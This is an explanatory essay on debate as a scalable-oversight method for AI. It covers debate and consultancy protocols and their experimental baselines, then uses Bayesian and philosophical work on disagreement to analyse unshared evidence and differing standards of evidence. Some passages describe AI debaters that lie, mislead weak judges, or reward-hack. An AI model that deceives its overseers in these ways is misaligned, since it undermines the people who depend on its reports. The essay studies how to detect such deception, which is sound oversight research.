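# Can adversarial debate help a weaker judge settle disagreements about evidence?

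## The debate proposal and the three ways a judge can fall short

In AI safety research, debate is a protocol in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge decides which is right. The judge is a person or a weaker AI model, and usually knows less or reasons less well than the debaters. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the protocol in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Debate is one method of scalable oversight, in which people or weaker models supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check.

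Such methods are needed because of how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score or rank a model's outputs, and training adjusts the model to produce more of what scores well. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. When they cannot, training favours answers that sound true, whether or not they are, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They use "unreliable experts" to mean systems that have access to the truth but may not report it accurately. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, gives the example of asking a model for molecules that might treat a new disease. The model may be able to combine information better than any human, but its list is close to useless if nobody knows why it gives those answers.

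Irving and colleagues describe tasks that are progressively harder for a person to supervise. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. Other tasks, such as a robot's backflip, are ones a person cannot perform but can recognise when a machine does them well. Harder still are tasks where the flaws in an answer are too subtle for a person to spot. A second system could point out a flaw, but its criticism may also be wrong, and that error would need to be pointed out in turn. In debate, the two systems attack each other's claims until the remaining dispute is simple enough for the judge to settle.

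### How the game works

Both debaters receive the question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The reward is zero-sum, meaning that one debater gains only what the other loses, so they have no incentive to collude against the judge.

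The paper's example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may feel certain after each statement and then change sides after the next, so the judge's confidence is a poor signal for when to stop. The debate should end when one debater has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind, and resigns.

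The debate follows a single line of argument rather than listing all the merits of Alaska and Bali, and a debater who abandons that line, as Alice would by switching to Hawaii, loses. Irving and colleagues want this, even though changing one's mind is often a virtue in human discussion, because they are describing debaters at the end of training, who already use the best arguments they have. If both debaters play well, the one short path they take through the argument is evidence about all the paths they did not take. The paper also offers an analogy from complexity theory for this claim.

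Debaters learn by self-play, in which copies of one model debate each other and the judge's verdicts supply the reward. Self-play keeps the opponents evenly matched, which debate needs because a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent could not refute. Human judges are too slow and expensive to score every game, so Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict their verdicts. After training, a user can skip the debate and take the model's opening answer, on the theory that the model has learned to give answers that would survive a challenge.

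*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind set-up that trains a single model in two roles. The generator writes a solution to a mathematics problem, and the critic looks for errors in it. A weaker model, which stays fixed during training, reads the solution and the critique and votes eight times on whether the generator should win. If the generator gets six votes, its reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25.

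The case for debate rests on a conjecture: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this is true, a debater who lies should expect to lose, and training should push both copies towards honesty. Irving and colleagues hope that both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium, a state of the game where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

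The debate proposal also depends on two conditions. Training has to find an equilibrium in which debaters are honest and stay near it. It might not, because debaters who have become honest could lose the ability to expose lies, and lying would then become a winning strategy again. The resulting systems also have to be about as capable as systems trained without safety measures, or developers will have a reason not to use debate.

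The rules of the game don't guarantee any of this, and Irving and colleagues treat the conjecture as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. A refutation wins only if the judge recognises it as one, so a lie that agrees with what the judge already believes may be very hard to defeat, however good the opponent's reply.

### What to compare a debate with

The questions that motivate debate have answers nobody can check, so experimenters cannot score verdicts on them. Researchers instead use questions with known answers and pick judges who do not know those answers. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes this design, usually called sandwiching, in which a non-expert judge uses the protocol and the experimenter measures how close the verdicts come to expert performance.

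Suppose such a judge picks the right answer in eighty of a hundred debates. To tell whether debate helped, we need to know how often the judge would have been right without it. The simplest baseline is direct answering, in which the judge answers with no help from a stronger system. When only the debaters have read the text a question is about, letting the judge read it too gives a natural upper comparison. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) includes both comparisons.

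In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ask each judge for an answer and a level of confidence before and after the debate, so they can count changes of mind in each direction. A comparison of average accuracy would miss these changes if, for example, a debate corrected ten judges and misled ten others.

If a judge does better with debate than with direct answering, the improvement may come from hearing a stronger system at all, rather than from the opposition between two. Consultancy controls for this by having a single AI system, the consultant, argue for one answer before the same judge, who can ask it questions. In the version that Michael and colleagues introduced, the consultant argues for the correct answer half of the time, and it gets twice a debater's length limit so that the judge can read as much argument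 per round as in a debate. They meant it as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which a person faces one expert who may be dishonest and whose claims the person cannot check. Consultancy is also close to everyday use, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares it to a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, though, because in half of the sessions the consultant defends a false answer and nobody contradicts it. Kenton and colleagues (2024) would therefore count a clear advantage over direct answering as much stronger evidence for debate than an advantage over consultancy.

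Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, compare four conditions, each of which adds something to the one before. The judge model starts with only the question, then gets a proposed answer to assess, then the proposer's defence of that answer, and finally an independent critic. Any improvement between the third and fourth conditions is due to the critic, which is the part of debate that the theory is about.

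### Assigned and chosen positions

In the 2018 proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Irving and colleagues see this as an advantage because neither debater has to lie and the developers do not deliberately train a system to deceive. In their experiments, however, including a small one with images, they decide in advance which debater is honest and which one lies. They reason that if an honest debater beats any liar, honesty is the winning strategy, and a debater that trains long enough should learn it.

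Bowman defended assigning positions to debaters when an audience member suggested peer review as a better model, since reviewers can criticise a paper without arguing for something they do not believe. Bowman replied that we can usually assume people believe the claims they want to argue for. He does not want to assume that about a language model, or assume that it picks the side its evidence best supports. He thinks a criminal trial is a closer comparison, because everyone's motives there are somewhat suspect.

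The objection to assigning sides is stronger for consultancy. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposes letting the consultant pick its side and rewarding it according to how likely the judge thinks that side is to be correct. A consultant that wants this reward and can predict the judge will argue for the truth whenever the best case for the truth is the more convincing one, even if it would prefer to mislead. If the two cases are equally convincing, a consultant that wants to deceive can give the wrong answer every time, whereas a randomly chosen side would be right half the time.

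Michael answered that the even split is there for measurement. If a consultant chooses its own side and is right 90% of the time, a judge who always agrees scores 90% without supervising anything. He thinks the fair comparison for open consultancy is a debate in which the model also chooses its answer. A second reply to Roger questioned whether an argument has a fixed degree of convincingness. One can write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A judge may accept either argument when reading it alone, but must compare them when given both.

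Later protocols gave debaters more choice over which side to argue. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 version, open debate, one debater argues for the answer the model would have given on its own and the other has to oppose it. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree. Assigning positions seems to be a better way to test whether a judge can tell a good case from a bad one, while letting debaters choose seems to better predict how a system would behave in use. A lead over assigned consultancy is therefore weak evidence of how debate would compare with a model that usually picks the right side.

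### Three reasons for needing help

These protocols assume that the judge is weaker than the debaters but don't specify how. The following invented example distinguishes three ways the judge could be weaker. A proponent and a sceptic, both experts, disagree about whether a drug works, and a judge has to decide between them.

In case A, the sceptic has seen an unpublished trial in which the drug did no better than a placebo. The proponent and the judge do not know of it. In case B, both experts and the judge have seen every trial, but the experts weigh one large trial differently. The proponent takes its good result as strong evidence, while the sceptic discounts it because many patients dropped out. In case C, the judge has all the data but cannot check the statistics used to draw a conclusion from it.

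Case A is a gap in evidence, where one party has evidence that another lacks. Case B is a gap in inferential standards, which are the prior probabilities, evidential weights and thresholds for belief that someone uses to get from evidence to a conclusion. Case C is a gap in reasoning, where the judge has the evidence but cannot carry out or check the reasoning from it to the answer.

A little probability makes the division more exact. Odds compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false, so a probability of 80% corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. To take account of new evidence, one multiplies the odds one held before by the likelihood ratio. Say that the proponent starts at even odds and thinks the large trial's good result four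 times as probable if the drug works as if it does not:

1:1 × 4 = 4:1, or a probability of 80%.

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. Each further trial multiplies the odds by its own ratio, provided its result is independent of the others given whether the drug works.

In case A, the sceptic's calculation includes a factor that the other two lack, and showing them the trial would supply it. In case B, no factor is missing, but the proponent and the sceptic disagree about the value of one. The proponent puts the large trial at 4, but the sceptic thinks the dropouts would have produced a good result about as easily with a useless drug, and so puts it at 1. Neither has anything left to show the other. They would have the same kind of disagreement if they agreed on the 4 but started from different odds, or if one would call a drug effective at 80% and the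 other only at 95%. In case C, the judge cannot work out the factor, and must either take somebody's word for it or find a way to test the experts' arithmetic without repeating it.

Irving and colleagues discuss all three difficulties under other names. On evidence, they say that two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin, and that whatever the debaters reveal must be impossible to fake. On reasoning, they imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. The debaters must narrow the dispute to one step that the judge can check. For arguments built from many weak pieces of evidence, they propose that debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak piece only if that confidence is overstated. This helps when the judge knows what would count as overstated,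 which is exactly what the two experts in case B disagree about.

The distinction matters for reading experiments, because they often use one gap as a stand-in for another. Debaters who could out-reason their judges were hard to find in 2018, so Irving and colleagues proposed giving the debaters information that the judge could not see. This substitutes a gap in knowledge for a gap in reasoning, or in terms of the example, uses case A to study case C. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues objected that the lasting differences between people and superhuman systems are likely to include mathematical and logical reasoning, and argued that experiments should also use such differences to create the gap between judge and debaters.

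## Disagreements that come from unshared evidence

Sharing a trial would end the disagreement in case A, but in case B the parties have nothing left to share. This difference suggests testing for unshared evidence by asking whether the parties would still disagree after full disclosure, that is, after exchanging all their relevant evidence and arguments. If they would not, their disagreement comes from unshared evidence.

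### Full disclosure as a test

Philosophers developed the idea while asking whether reasonable people can disagree. In *Reasonable Religious Disagreements*, Feldman describes a class of students who disagreed about God's existence and still thought each other reasonable. He asks whether they could be right to think so once they had "shared their evidence", meaning they had discussed the topic fully and held back nothing relevant. Bergmann (2009), in *Rational disagreement after full disclosure*, uses a slightly weaker condition, in which each person tells the other all the relevant evidence they can think of.

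Reasonable disagreement is easy to explain when people haven't shared their evidence. In Feldman's example, Early and Late both watch the six o'clock news, which forecasts rain for the next day. Early goes to bed, while Late stays up and hears a revised forecast of no rain. They wake up with different but reasonable beliefs. Once Late mentions the revised forecast, it is much harder to see how they could reasonably go on disagreeing.

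Case A works in the same way. Suppose that all three people start at even odds on whether the drug works. The published trial has a likelihood ratio of 4. The unpublished trial has a ratio of 0.1, so its poor result is ten times as probable if the drug does not work as if it does. The proponent and the judge know only the published trial, which puts them at 4:1, or 80%. The sceptic knows both:

1:1 × 4 × 0.1 = 0.4:1, or about 29%.

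When the sceptic shows them the unpublished trial, the proponent and the judge multiply their odds by 0.1 and also arrive at about 29%. The order of reading doesn't matter, since someone who read the unpublished trial first would fall to about 9% and then rise to 29%. Feldman makes the same point about a detective who finds evidence against one suspect and then equally good evidence against another. Her earlier belief that the first suspect was guilty gives her no reason to keep believing it.

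Many real disagreements come partly from unshared evidence and partly from weighing the same evidence differently. Suppose the sceptic also discounts the published trial, as in case B, and gives it a ratio of 1. Before they share anything, the proponent's odds are 4:1 and the sceptic's are 0.1:1, a fortyfold difference. Afterwards, the proponent's odds are 0.4:1 and the sceptic's are still 0.1:1. Sharing evidence has removed a factor of ten, and the remaining factor of four is due to how they weigh the published trial.

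The test is harder to apply when people disagree about what counts as evidence. Holley objects in *Religious Disagreements and Epistemic Rationality* (2013) that completely shared evidence is unrealistic in religious disputes, because people with different starting points usually disagree about what the evidence is as well as how to weigh it. Similarly, if only one of two doctors counted patients' own impressions of a drug as evidence, they might not agree on when they had disclosed all their evidence.

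### The agreement theorem

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that, under three conditions, two people cannot knowingly go on disagreeing, even if neither ever shows the other any evidence.

The two people have a common prior, meaning that they would give every possible state of the world the same probability if neither had any private information. They also update by Bayes' rule, the general form of the multiplication above, so each person's posterior (their probability after taking account of their evidence) depends only on the common prior and on what that person has learned. Finally, their posteriors are common knowledge, which means that each person knows both posteriors, knows that the other knows them, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. Two people who tell each other their posteriors, and trust each other, have common knowledge of them. If all three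 premises hold, the posteriors are equal.

To prove this, let P be the set of states of the world that their common knowledge leaves open. The first person might have learned different things in different parts of P, but her posterior must be the same in every case, say 70%, because otherwise it would not be common knowledge. Since the claim has a probability of 70% in each of the cases that make up P, it has a probability of 70% in P as a whole. By the same argument, if the second person's posterior is 40%, the claim has a probability of 40% in P as a whole. But two people with a common prior give the claim a single probability in P, so both posteriors must equal it.

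Aumann also shows why it is not enough for each person to know the other's posterior. His example has two people, here called Ann and Ben, and four equally probable states of the world.

| State | The claim is | Ann can narrow it down to | Ben can narrow it down to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | 1 or 2 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| 2 | false | 1 or 2 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| 3 | false | 3 or 4 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| 4 | true | 3 or 4 | 4 |

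Suppose the actual state is 1. Ann gives the claim a probability of 1/2 and Ben gives it 1/3. Ann knows Ben's number because he would give it 1/3 in both state 1 and state 2. Ben knows Ann's number because she would give it 1/2 in every state. But Ben thinks the state might be 3, and in state 3 Ann would not know whether he gave it 1/3 or was certain of it. Their numbers are not common knowledge, so they can differ.

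The common prior is the premise most open to dispute. Feinberg (1995) showed in *A Converse to the Agreement Theorem* that without it, people can in many cases have common knowledge that they disagree. Aumann pointed out that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree heartily. He thought this might count against common priors but did not prove much, since each person may suspect the other of systematic errors in working out probabilities.

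### Reaching agreement by exchanging probabilities

Aumann illustrates how a conversation could produce this common knowledge. Two people regard every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. Each tosses it once in private, and one gets heads while the other gets tails. The one who got heads now gives heads on the next toss a probability of 2/3, and the other gives it 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

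*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) studies a dialogue in which two people with a common prior take turns announcing their posteriors, and each revises after every announcement. If each of them could have learned only finitely many different things, they reach the same posterior after a finite number of steps.

In the example of Ann and Ben, Ann starts by announcing a probability of 1/2. Ben learns nothing from this because she would have said it in any state. Ben then announces 1/3, which lets Ann rule out state 4. If the state were 3, Ann would now know it and drop to zero, but she announces 1/2 again. Ben can therefore rule out state 3, which leaves him with states 1 and 2, so he moves to 1/2 too.

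The general argument follows the same pattern. Each announcement can rule out possibilities, and there are only finitely many of them, so at some point neither person's announcement rules anything out. Their posteriors are then common knowledge, and by Aumann's theorem they are equal. An outsider might see little progress until then. Ann said the same number twice, and Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis constructed longer examples in which both people repeat their numbers for many rounds before one of them changes theirs.

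However, a probability conveys little of the evidence behind it. Aumann adds a variation in which neither person knows how many tosses the other has made. If one of them tosses four times and gets three heads, her posterior is 2/3, the same as if she had tossed once and got heads. Suppose the other has got one head in four tosses, so his posterior is 1/3. If she also made four tosses, their pooled record is four heads in eight, and the right probability of heads on the next toss is 1/2. If she made only one, the pooled record is two heads in five, and the right probability is 3/7 (about 43%). He hears "2/3" in both cases. Further rounds of announcements may reveal which record she has, and Aumann's theorem guarantees that the exchange will not stop while their probabilities differ.

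There is no similar guarantee that they end up where the pooled evidence would put them. Suppose a drug either helps or harms, and a large, conclusive trial compares two groups of patients, red and blue. The proponent knows that the red group received the drug but has not seen the outcomes. The sceptic knows that the red group did better but not which group received the drug. If each group was equally likely to get the drug, neither has learned anything about whether it helps. Both announce 50%, as they would have whichever group had received the drug and whichever had done better, so they agree immediately and learn nothing from each other's numbers. If they had combined what they knew, they would have known that the drug helps.

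Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that such cases are exceptional. For almost all priors, different findings lead to different posteriors, so each person can infer the other's finding from the probability they announce. If the red group had been 60% likely to receive the drug, for instance, the sceptic would have announced 60%. The proponent could then have worked out that the red group did better, and become certain. But this requires both people to state exact probabilities and to know how the other would have responded to every possible finding. In practice, two informed people may well agree without having pooled all their evidence, so a judge should not assume that the answer they agree on is the best one their evidence could support.

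Aaronson (2005), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, showed that two people with a common prior can, with high probability, bring their probability estimates within ε of each other by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits. Coming within ten percentage points therefore takes on the order of a hundred bits, and coming within one takes on the order of ten thousand. The bound does not depend on how much the two people know.

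The computation is much harder. Aaronson describes a procedure that lets agents with limited computing power imitate the conversation, but its running time grows exponentially in 1/ε⁶, which is already a million when ε is 0.1. His bound also limits how far apart the two people are, not how far they are from the pooled verdict, and the proponent and the sceptic in the coded trial meet it without exchanging any bits.

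All of these results assume people announce their real posteriors. Debaters rewarded for winning have no commitment to do this, so a judge needs some other reason to expect that their evidence will be revealed.

### What a judge can learn from dissent alone

Suppose that in case A the proponent hears the sceptic's figure of 29% but not the reason for it. Suppose the proponent also knows that the sceptic started at even odds and gave the published trial a likelihood ratio of 4. That trial alone would have put the sceptic at 4:1, but 29% is odds of about 0.4:1, so the sceptic must have given the unshared trial a likelihood ratio of about 0.1. The proponent can then move to 29% without seeing the unshared trial.

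Usually nobody knows this much about a dissenter, but the dissent can still be informative. Feldman's slogan is "evidence of evidence is evidence." He imagines two detectives, one with evidence against Lefty and the other with evidence against Righty, when only one suspect can be guilty. Each detective reasonably believes her own suspect is guilty. When each learns that the other has equally strong evidence against the other suspect, both should suspend judgment, even if neither has seen the other's evidence. A detective who still favoured the evidence she happened to find would need a reason to think it better.

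Disagreement can also suggest that one has made a mistake. Feldman and Warfield (2010), in *Disagreement*, describe a weather forecaster whose equally good competitor disagrees with her about the weekend, and who wonders whether the competitor has extra information. They contrast her with an economist whose colleague has examined the same information but reached a different view on interest rates. The economist doesn't have to worry about missing data, but he has to consider that his own reasoning may be wrong.

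Evidence of this second kind, which philosophers call higher-order evidence, bears on whether someone has judged the evidence well rather than directly on the claim in question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Religious Disagreement* describes a detective who concludes that Lefty is guilty after staying up all night with the files. Her lack of sleep is equally probable whether Lefty or Righty did it, so its likelihood ratio as evidence about the crime is 1. A well-rested colleague could ignore it, but it gives the tired detective a reason to doubt her conclusion.

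How much dissent should count depends on who the dissenter is. Philosophers call people "epistemic peers" if they are roughly equal in intelligence, reasoning ability and background information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) gives the example of Janice and Danny, who often get different answers to their math homework. When their answers have differed, each has been right 40% of the time, and both have been wrong 20% of the time. So even if Danny was confident in an answer before he found that Janice had a different one, their record suggests that each answer has a 40% chance of being right.

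Equal reliability doesn't always lead to this result. The encyclopedia also imagines someone who thinks Taylor is as likely as he is to judge correctly whether global warming is happening. He is very confident that it is happening, and he expects Taylor to be right because he expects her to agree. If she denied it, he would put the chance that he was right and she was wrong at over 95%.

Philosophers disagree about how much someone who has already examined the evidence should change their view when a peer disagrees. Lougheed (2019), in *Disagreement and Change of View*, calls the two main positions conciliationism and non-conciliationism, also known as the steadfast view. Conciliationists hold that the person must become less confident and, on strong versions, must give up the belief. Steadfast philosophers hold that the person may, at least sometimes, keep the belief unchanged.

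The argument for conciliation relies on symmetry. If two peers give opposite answers, one of them has made a mistake, and neither has more reason to blame the other than themselves. Either could object that the evidence supports their own answer, so the other must be wrong. To rule out this objection, David Christensen proposes that people should not use the reasoning behind their own belief to decide how much weight a dissenter deserves, a principle Lougheed calls the Independence Thesis. Otherwise anyone could dismiss a dissenter simply for dissenting.

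Kelly (2006), in *Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, rejects this line of thought, arguing that disagreement is not a good reason for scepticism or a change of view once someone has scrutinised the evidence thoroughly. This position is attractive partly because it lets a careful person keep a well-supported belief when somebody else has misread the evidence. Feldman usually favours suspending judgment, but he allows something similar for astrology. If two people examine the evidence and one comes away believing in astrology, he thinks that person has made a mistake.

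Conciliationism is itself controversial, so a consistent conciliationist would seem to have to become less confident in it. Feldman and Warfield report that Adam Elga avoids this by recommending conciliation on every topic except disagreement itself. They also report Kelly's later view that a person should believe whatever their total evidence supports. Feldman (2009), in *Evidentialism, higher-order evidence, and disagreement*, likewise concludes that there is no true general rule for responding to disagreement beyond following the evidence.

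This dispute matters less when evidence is unshared, because the steadfast argument concerns people who have examined the same evidence. If a dissenter may know of another trial, there is good reason to ask about it, whichever side of the dispute is right. King (2012), in *Disagreement*, argues that two people rarely have exactly the same evidence on complicated questions. He doesn't think this makes dissent safe to ignore, since it is often unclear which of them is in a better position to judge.

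The judge in a debate is normally less expert than the debaters, and might sensibly defer to either of them alone. But when they disagree, the judge learns little from their opinions. Suppose two experts disagree about whether a drug works, and that each is right nine times out of ten, with independent errors. The proponent's belief that the drug works has a likelihood ratio of 9, and the sceptic's belief that it does not has a ratio of 1/9. Their product is 1, so the judge's odds stay the same. Only what the experts say in support of their opinions can change those odds.

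If the experimenters assign the positions, the judge learns nothing from either debater's position alone. A sceptic told to oppose the drug will oppose it whether or not it works. Suppose instead that the sceptic is free to agree, and that the judge expects opposition with a probability of 30% if the drug works and 60% if it does not. Opposition then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5, and lowers the judge's probability that the drug works from 80% to about 67% before the sceptic has given any reasons. Protocols that let a debater or critic choose a side, such as the one Elasky and colleagues use, can therefore give the judge evidence that assigned debate does not.

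### Evidence that is hard to share

Some evidence may be impossible to put into words. The philosophers Peter van Inwagen and David Lewis disagreed for years about whether free will is compatible with determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. In King's lightly fictionalised version, they still disagree after reading the same books and articles, attending the same conferences and keeping matching logs of the hours they spend thinking about freedom. Van Inwagen suggested in a 1996 essay that he might have some insight that Lewis lacked and that he could not communicate, even though Lewis understood everything he said.

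King points out that on some accounts a person's evidence includes experiences and intuitions as well as arguments. Someone can report an intuition without the listener coming to share it. If experiences and intuitions count as evidence, van Inwagen and Lewis never reached full disclosure, and their disagreement might still be like case A. If only arguments count, they came as close to full disclosure as anyone is likely to, and their disagreement looks more like case B. An observer who read their whole exchange could not tell which case it was.

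Feldman doubts that private insight can justify either side in keeping its belief. He imagines two honest people with equally good eyesight looking out at the same quad. One seems to see the dean in the middle and the other sees nobody there. He thinks both should suspend judgment once they have told each other what they see, because something has gone wrong with one of them and neither knows which. He thinks the same of two people with opposing insights, since each now has evidence that the other's insight exists. Conee disagrees in *Rational Disagreement Defended* (2010), arguing that even peers who know that they share all the relevant considerations may rationally regard their evidence as different, and may therefore be justified in different beliefs. Bergmann also thinks that both sides can rationally go on disagreeing after full disclosure. The main question is whether having an insight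 gives someone better evidence than hearing about it would. According to Feldman and Warfield, van Inwagen cannot give up his beliefs in many such cases, but also cannot satisfactorily answer the arguments for doing so.

A track record can sometimes take the place of the missing description. Suppose a nurse often senses that a patient has a dangerous infection but cannot say why. If she has had this feeling about 60% of the patients who turned out to have one and 10% of those who did not, her feeling has a likelihood ratio of 6. A judge can use that number without sharing the feeling. This method requires past cases in which somebody found out the truth, and there are none for free will.

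A different difficulty arises if the sceptic can describe the unpublished trial but cannot produce it. The judge's new evidence is then the sceptic's statement, and its value depends on how likely the sceptic would be to make it if it were false. Suppose the trial had an 8% chance of failing if the drug works and an 80% chance if it does not, so that a failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.1. If the sceptic always reports the result truthfully, a report of failure has the same ratio.

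Now suppose that the sceptic would falsely report a failure half the time if the trial had succeeded. The judge would then have a 54% chance of hearing about a failure if the drug works (8% plus half of 92%) and a 90% chance if it does not (80% plus half of 20%). The ratio of the two rises to 0.6, so the report moves the judge from 80% to only about 71%. The sceptic, who has seen the trial, is at 29%, which leaves them 42 points apart even though the sceptic has told the judge everything. For the test to classify this disagreement correctly, full disclosure has to mean that the judge sees the trial itself, or at least has enough reason to trust the report. Irving and colleagues' condition that debaters reveal only what they cannot fake is meant to provide that reason.

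Testimony also makes it easy to count the same evidence twice. A second expert who says the trial failed adds nothing if he is repeating what the sceptic told him. A judge who mistook the two statements for reports of separate trials would multiply the odds by 0.1 twice and end up at about 4% instead of 29%.

Other evidence can be communicated, but there is too much of it to share in full. King describes two typical philosophers who specialise in the same problem and have discussed it at conferences and in letters. They know many of the same arguments, but each still knows some that the other does not. He thinks most expert disagreements are like this, even if only arguments count as evidence. Beginners can match their evidence more easily because they have so little of it.

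A summary can sometimes replace the full evidence without loss. In Aumann's coin example, a person who has made a million tosses needs to report only the number of tosses and the number of heads. The listener can then calculate the same probability as someone who watched every toss. This works because both people accept that the tosses are independent and that the coin's bias stays the same. If the listener suspects that someone swapped the coin halfway through, they also need to know the order of the tosses.

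The records of a clinical trial are much harder to summarise safely. A likelihood ratio of 4 is an adequate summary for someone who would have calculated 4 from the records. The sceptic in case B would not have calculated 4, because many patients dropped out. A judge who receives only the summary cannot account for the dropouts unless somebody who has read the records mentions them, and an advocate for the drug may prefer not to.

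## Disagreements over how evidence should be weighed

In case B, both experts have read the full trial records and know about the dropouts, but they still disagree about what the trial shows. This is a disagreement over inferential standards, meaning one that persists after full disclosure even though neither side has made a reasoning error. The definition excludes errors because an expert who multiplied two ratios wrongly might also keep disagreeing after seeing all the evidence, but would stop once somebody pointed out the mistake.

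Philosophers usually call people's standards for weighing evidence "epistemic standards". Walker (2022), in *Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement*, quotes Miriam Schoenfield's list of ways to think of them. Some people take them to be rules about what to believe given certain evidence, and others take them to be beliefs about the right way to form beliefs. For a Bayesian, they are a person's prior and conditional probabilities.

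### Four ways in which standards differ

Experts can start from different priors. Suppose a proponent and a sceptic of a drug both give a trial a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of the drug working, but the proponent starts at even odds and the sceptic at 1:9. The trial moves the proponent to 4:1, or 80%, and the sceptic to 4:9, or about 31%. This difference shrinks if more trials give the same result. After five such trials, the odds are 1,024:1 and about 114:1, so both experts are more than 99% sure that the drug works.

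Experts can also disagree about likelihoods, meaning how probable a result would be if the drug worked and if it did not. More trials may not resolve this, because the experts can disagree about each new trial in the same way. In Aumann's theorem, this also counts as a difference in priors, because a common prior covers both whether the drug works and the results of each trial.

People who agree on a probability can still disagree if they have different thresholds for belief. If two regulators both think a drug has an 85% chance of working, but one requires 80% and the other 95%, they will give opposite answers to the question "Does it work?"

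Finally, people can disagree about what counts as evidence. A doctor who ignores patients' own impressions of a drug in effect assigns those impressions a likelihood ratio of 1. If she thinks they are uninformative, evidence that they predicted recovery in the past might change her mind. That evidence would make no difference if she excludes them on principle, as a court may exclude an improperly obtained confession however informative it is. In the extreme case, which philosophers call deep disagreement, the parties lack the shared background commitments that argument normally relies on.

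### How more evidence can widen a gap

In one version of case B, both experts have seen the two trials from case A. They start at even odds and agree that the published trial has a ratio of 4. The sceptic gives the failed trial a ratio of 0.1. The proponent thinks the dose in that trial was too low for even a good drug to show much effect, so gives it a ratio of 0.5.

Sceptic: 1:1 × 4 × 0.1 = 0.4:1, or about 29%.

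Proponent: 1:1 × 4 × 0.5 = 2:1, or about 67%.

Now suppose that researchers repeat the low-dose trial several times, and it fails every time.

| Failed low-dose trials | Sceptic | Proponent | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 1 | 29% | 67% | 38 |
| 2 | 4% | 50% | 46 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 33% | 33 |
| 4 | 0.04% | 20% | 20 |

The second failure widens the percentage-point gap between the experts, even though both saw it and became less confident in the drug. Each failure also makes the ratio between their odds five times larger. After enough failures, the gap shrinks because both probabilities approach zero.

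The proponent and the sceptic approach the same limit only because they agree that a failure counts against the drug. In the original case B, the proponent gave a good result with many dropouts a likelihood ratio of 4, and the sceptic gave it 1. Starting from even odds, five such results would take the proponent to 99.9% and leave the sceptic at 50%, and further results of this kind would not change her estimate.

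### When nobody is sure what the evidence means

The sceptic in that example is certain that trials with many dropouts show nothing. The statistician Leonard Savage argued in 1954 that a less dogmatic Bayesian, who does not rule out the truth, will eventually learn it if the evidence is informative. Two such people who see the same long run of evidence should therefore end up agreeing, however different their priors.

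Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that this conclusion depends on people knowing how the evidence relates to the truth. In the standard model, everyone might know that trials succeed 70% of the time if a drug works and 30% if it does not, so the success rate settles the question after enough trials. Acemoglu and colleagues instead let people be unsure of these rates, without completely ruling out any value.

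They defend this assumption with the example of a university president considering a promotion. The head of department says that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. The president would be more impressed by five papers in it than by three, but if the candidate had 2,000, the president would start to doubt the head's description of the journal.

The same kind of doubt can leave two experts in permanent disagreement. For example, the success rate over thousands of trials might settle at 70%, and both experts might think a working drug would certainly produce that rate. The proponent thinks there is a 1% chance that a useless drug would produce it too, because of some flaw in how the trials are run. The sceptic puts that chance at 40%. Their likelihood ratios are 100 and 2.5, so if both start at even odds, the proponent ends up 99% confident that the drug works and the sceptic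 71%. Both expect future trials to succeed 70% of the time, so more trials of the same design cannot settle their dispute.

Acemoglu and colleagues' main result is that, for any standard model, they can construct an arbitrarily small amount of uncertainty that leaves both people almost certain that their beliefs will differ substantially in the end.

A likelihood ratio can be large or small even when both of its probabilities are tiny. Suppose that if the drug works, the proponent is 99% sure the long-run success rate will be 70%, while the sceptic is 99% sure it will be 71%. The rate turns out to be exactly 70%. The proponent, who thought this very unlikely with a useless drug, is now almost certain that the drug works. The sceptic had given a rate of 70% a probability of only 0.1% if the drug works and 0.3% if it does not. Her likelihood ratio is therefore 1/3, which lowers her probability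 that the drug works from 50% to 25%. She would still have ended up at 25% if both of her probabilities for the 70% rate had been ten times smaller. Acemoglu and colleagues show that lasting disagreement is possible even if both people expect the same rate.

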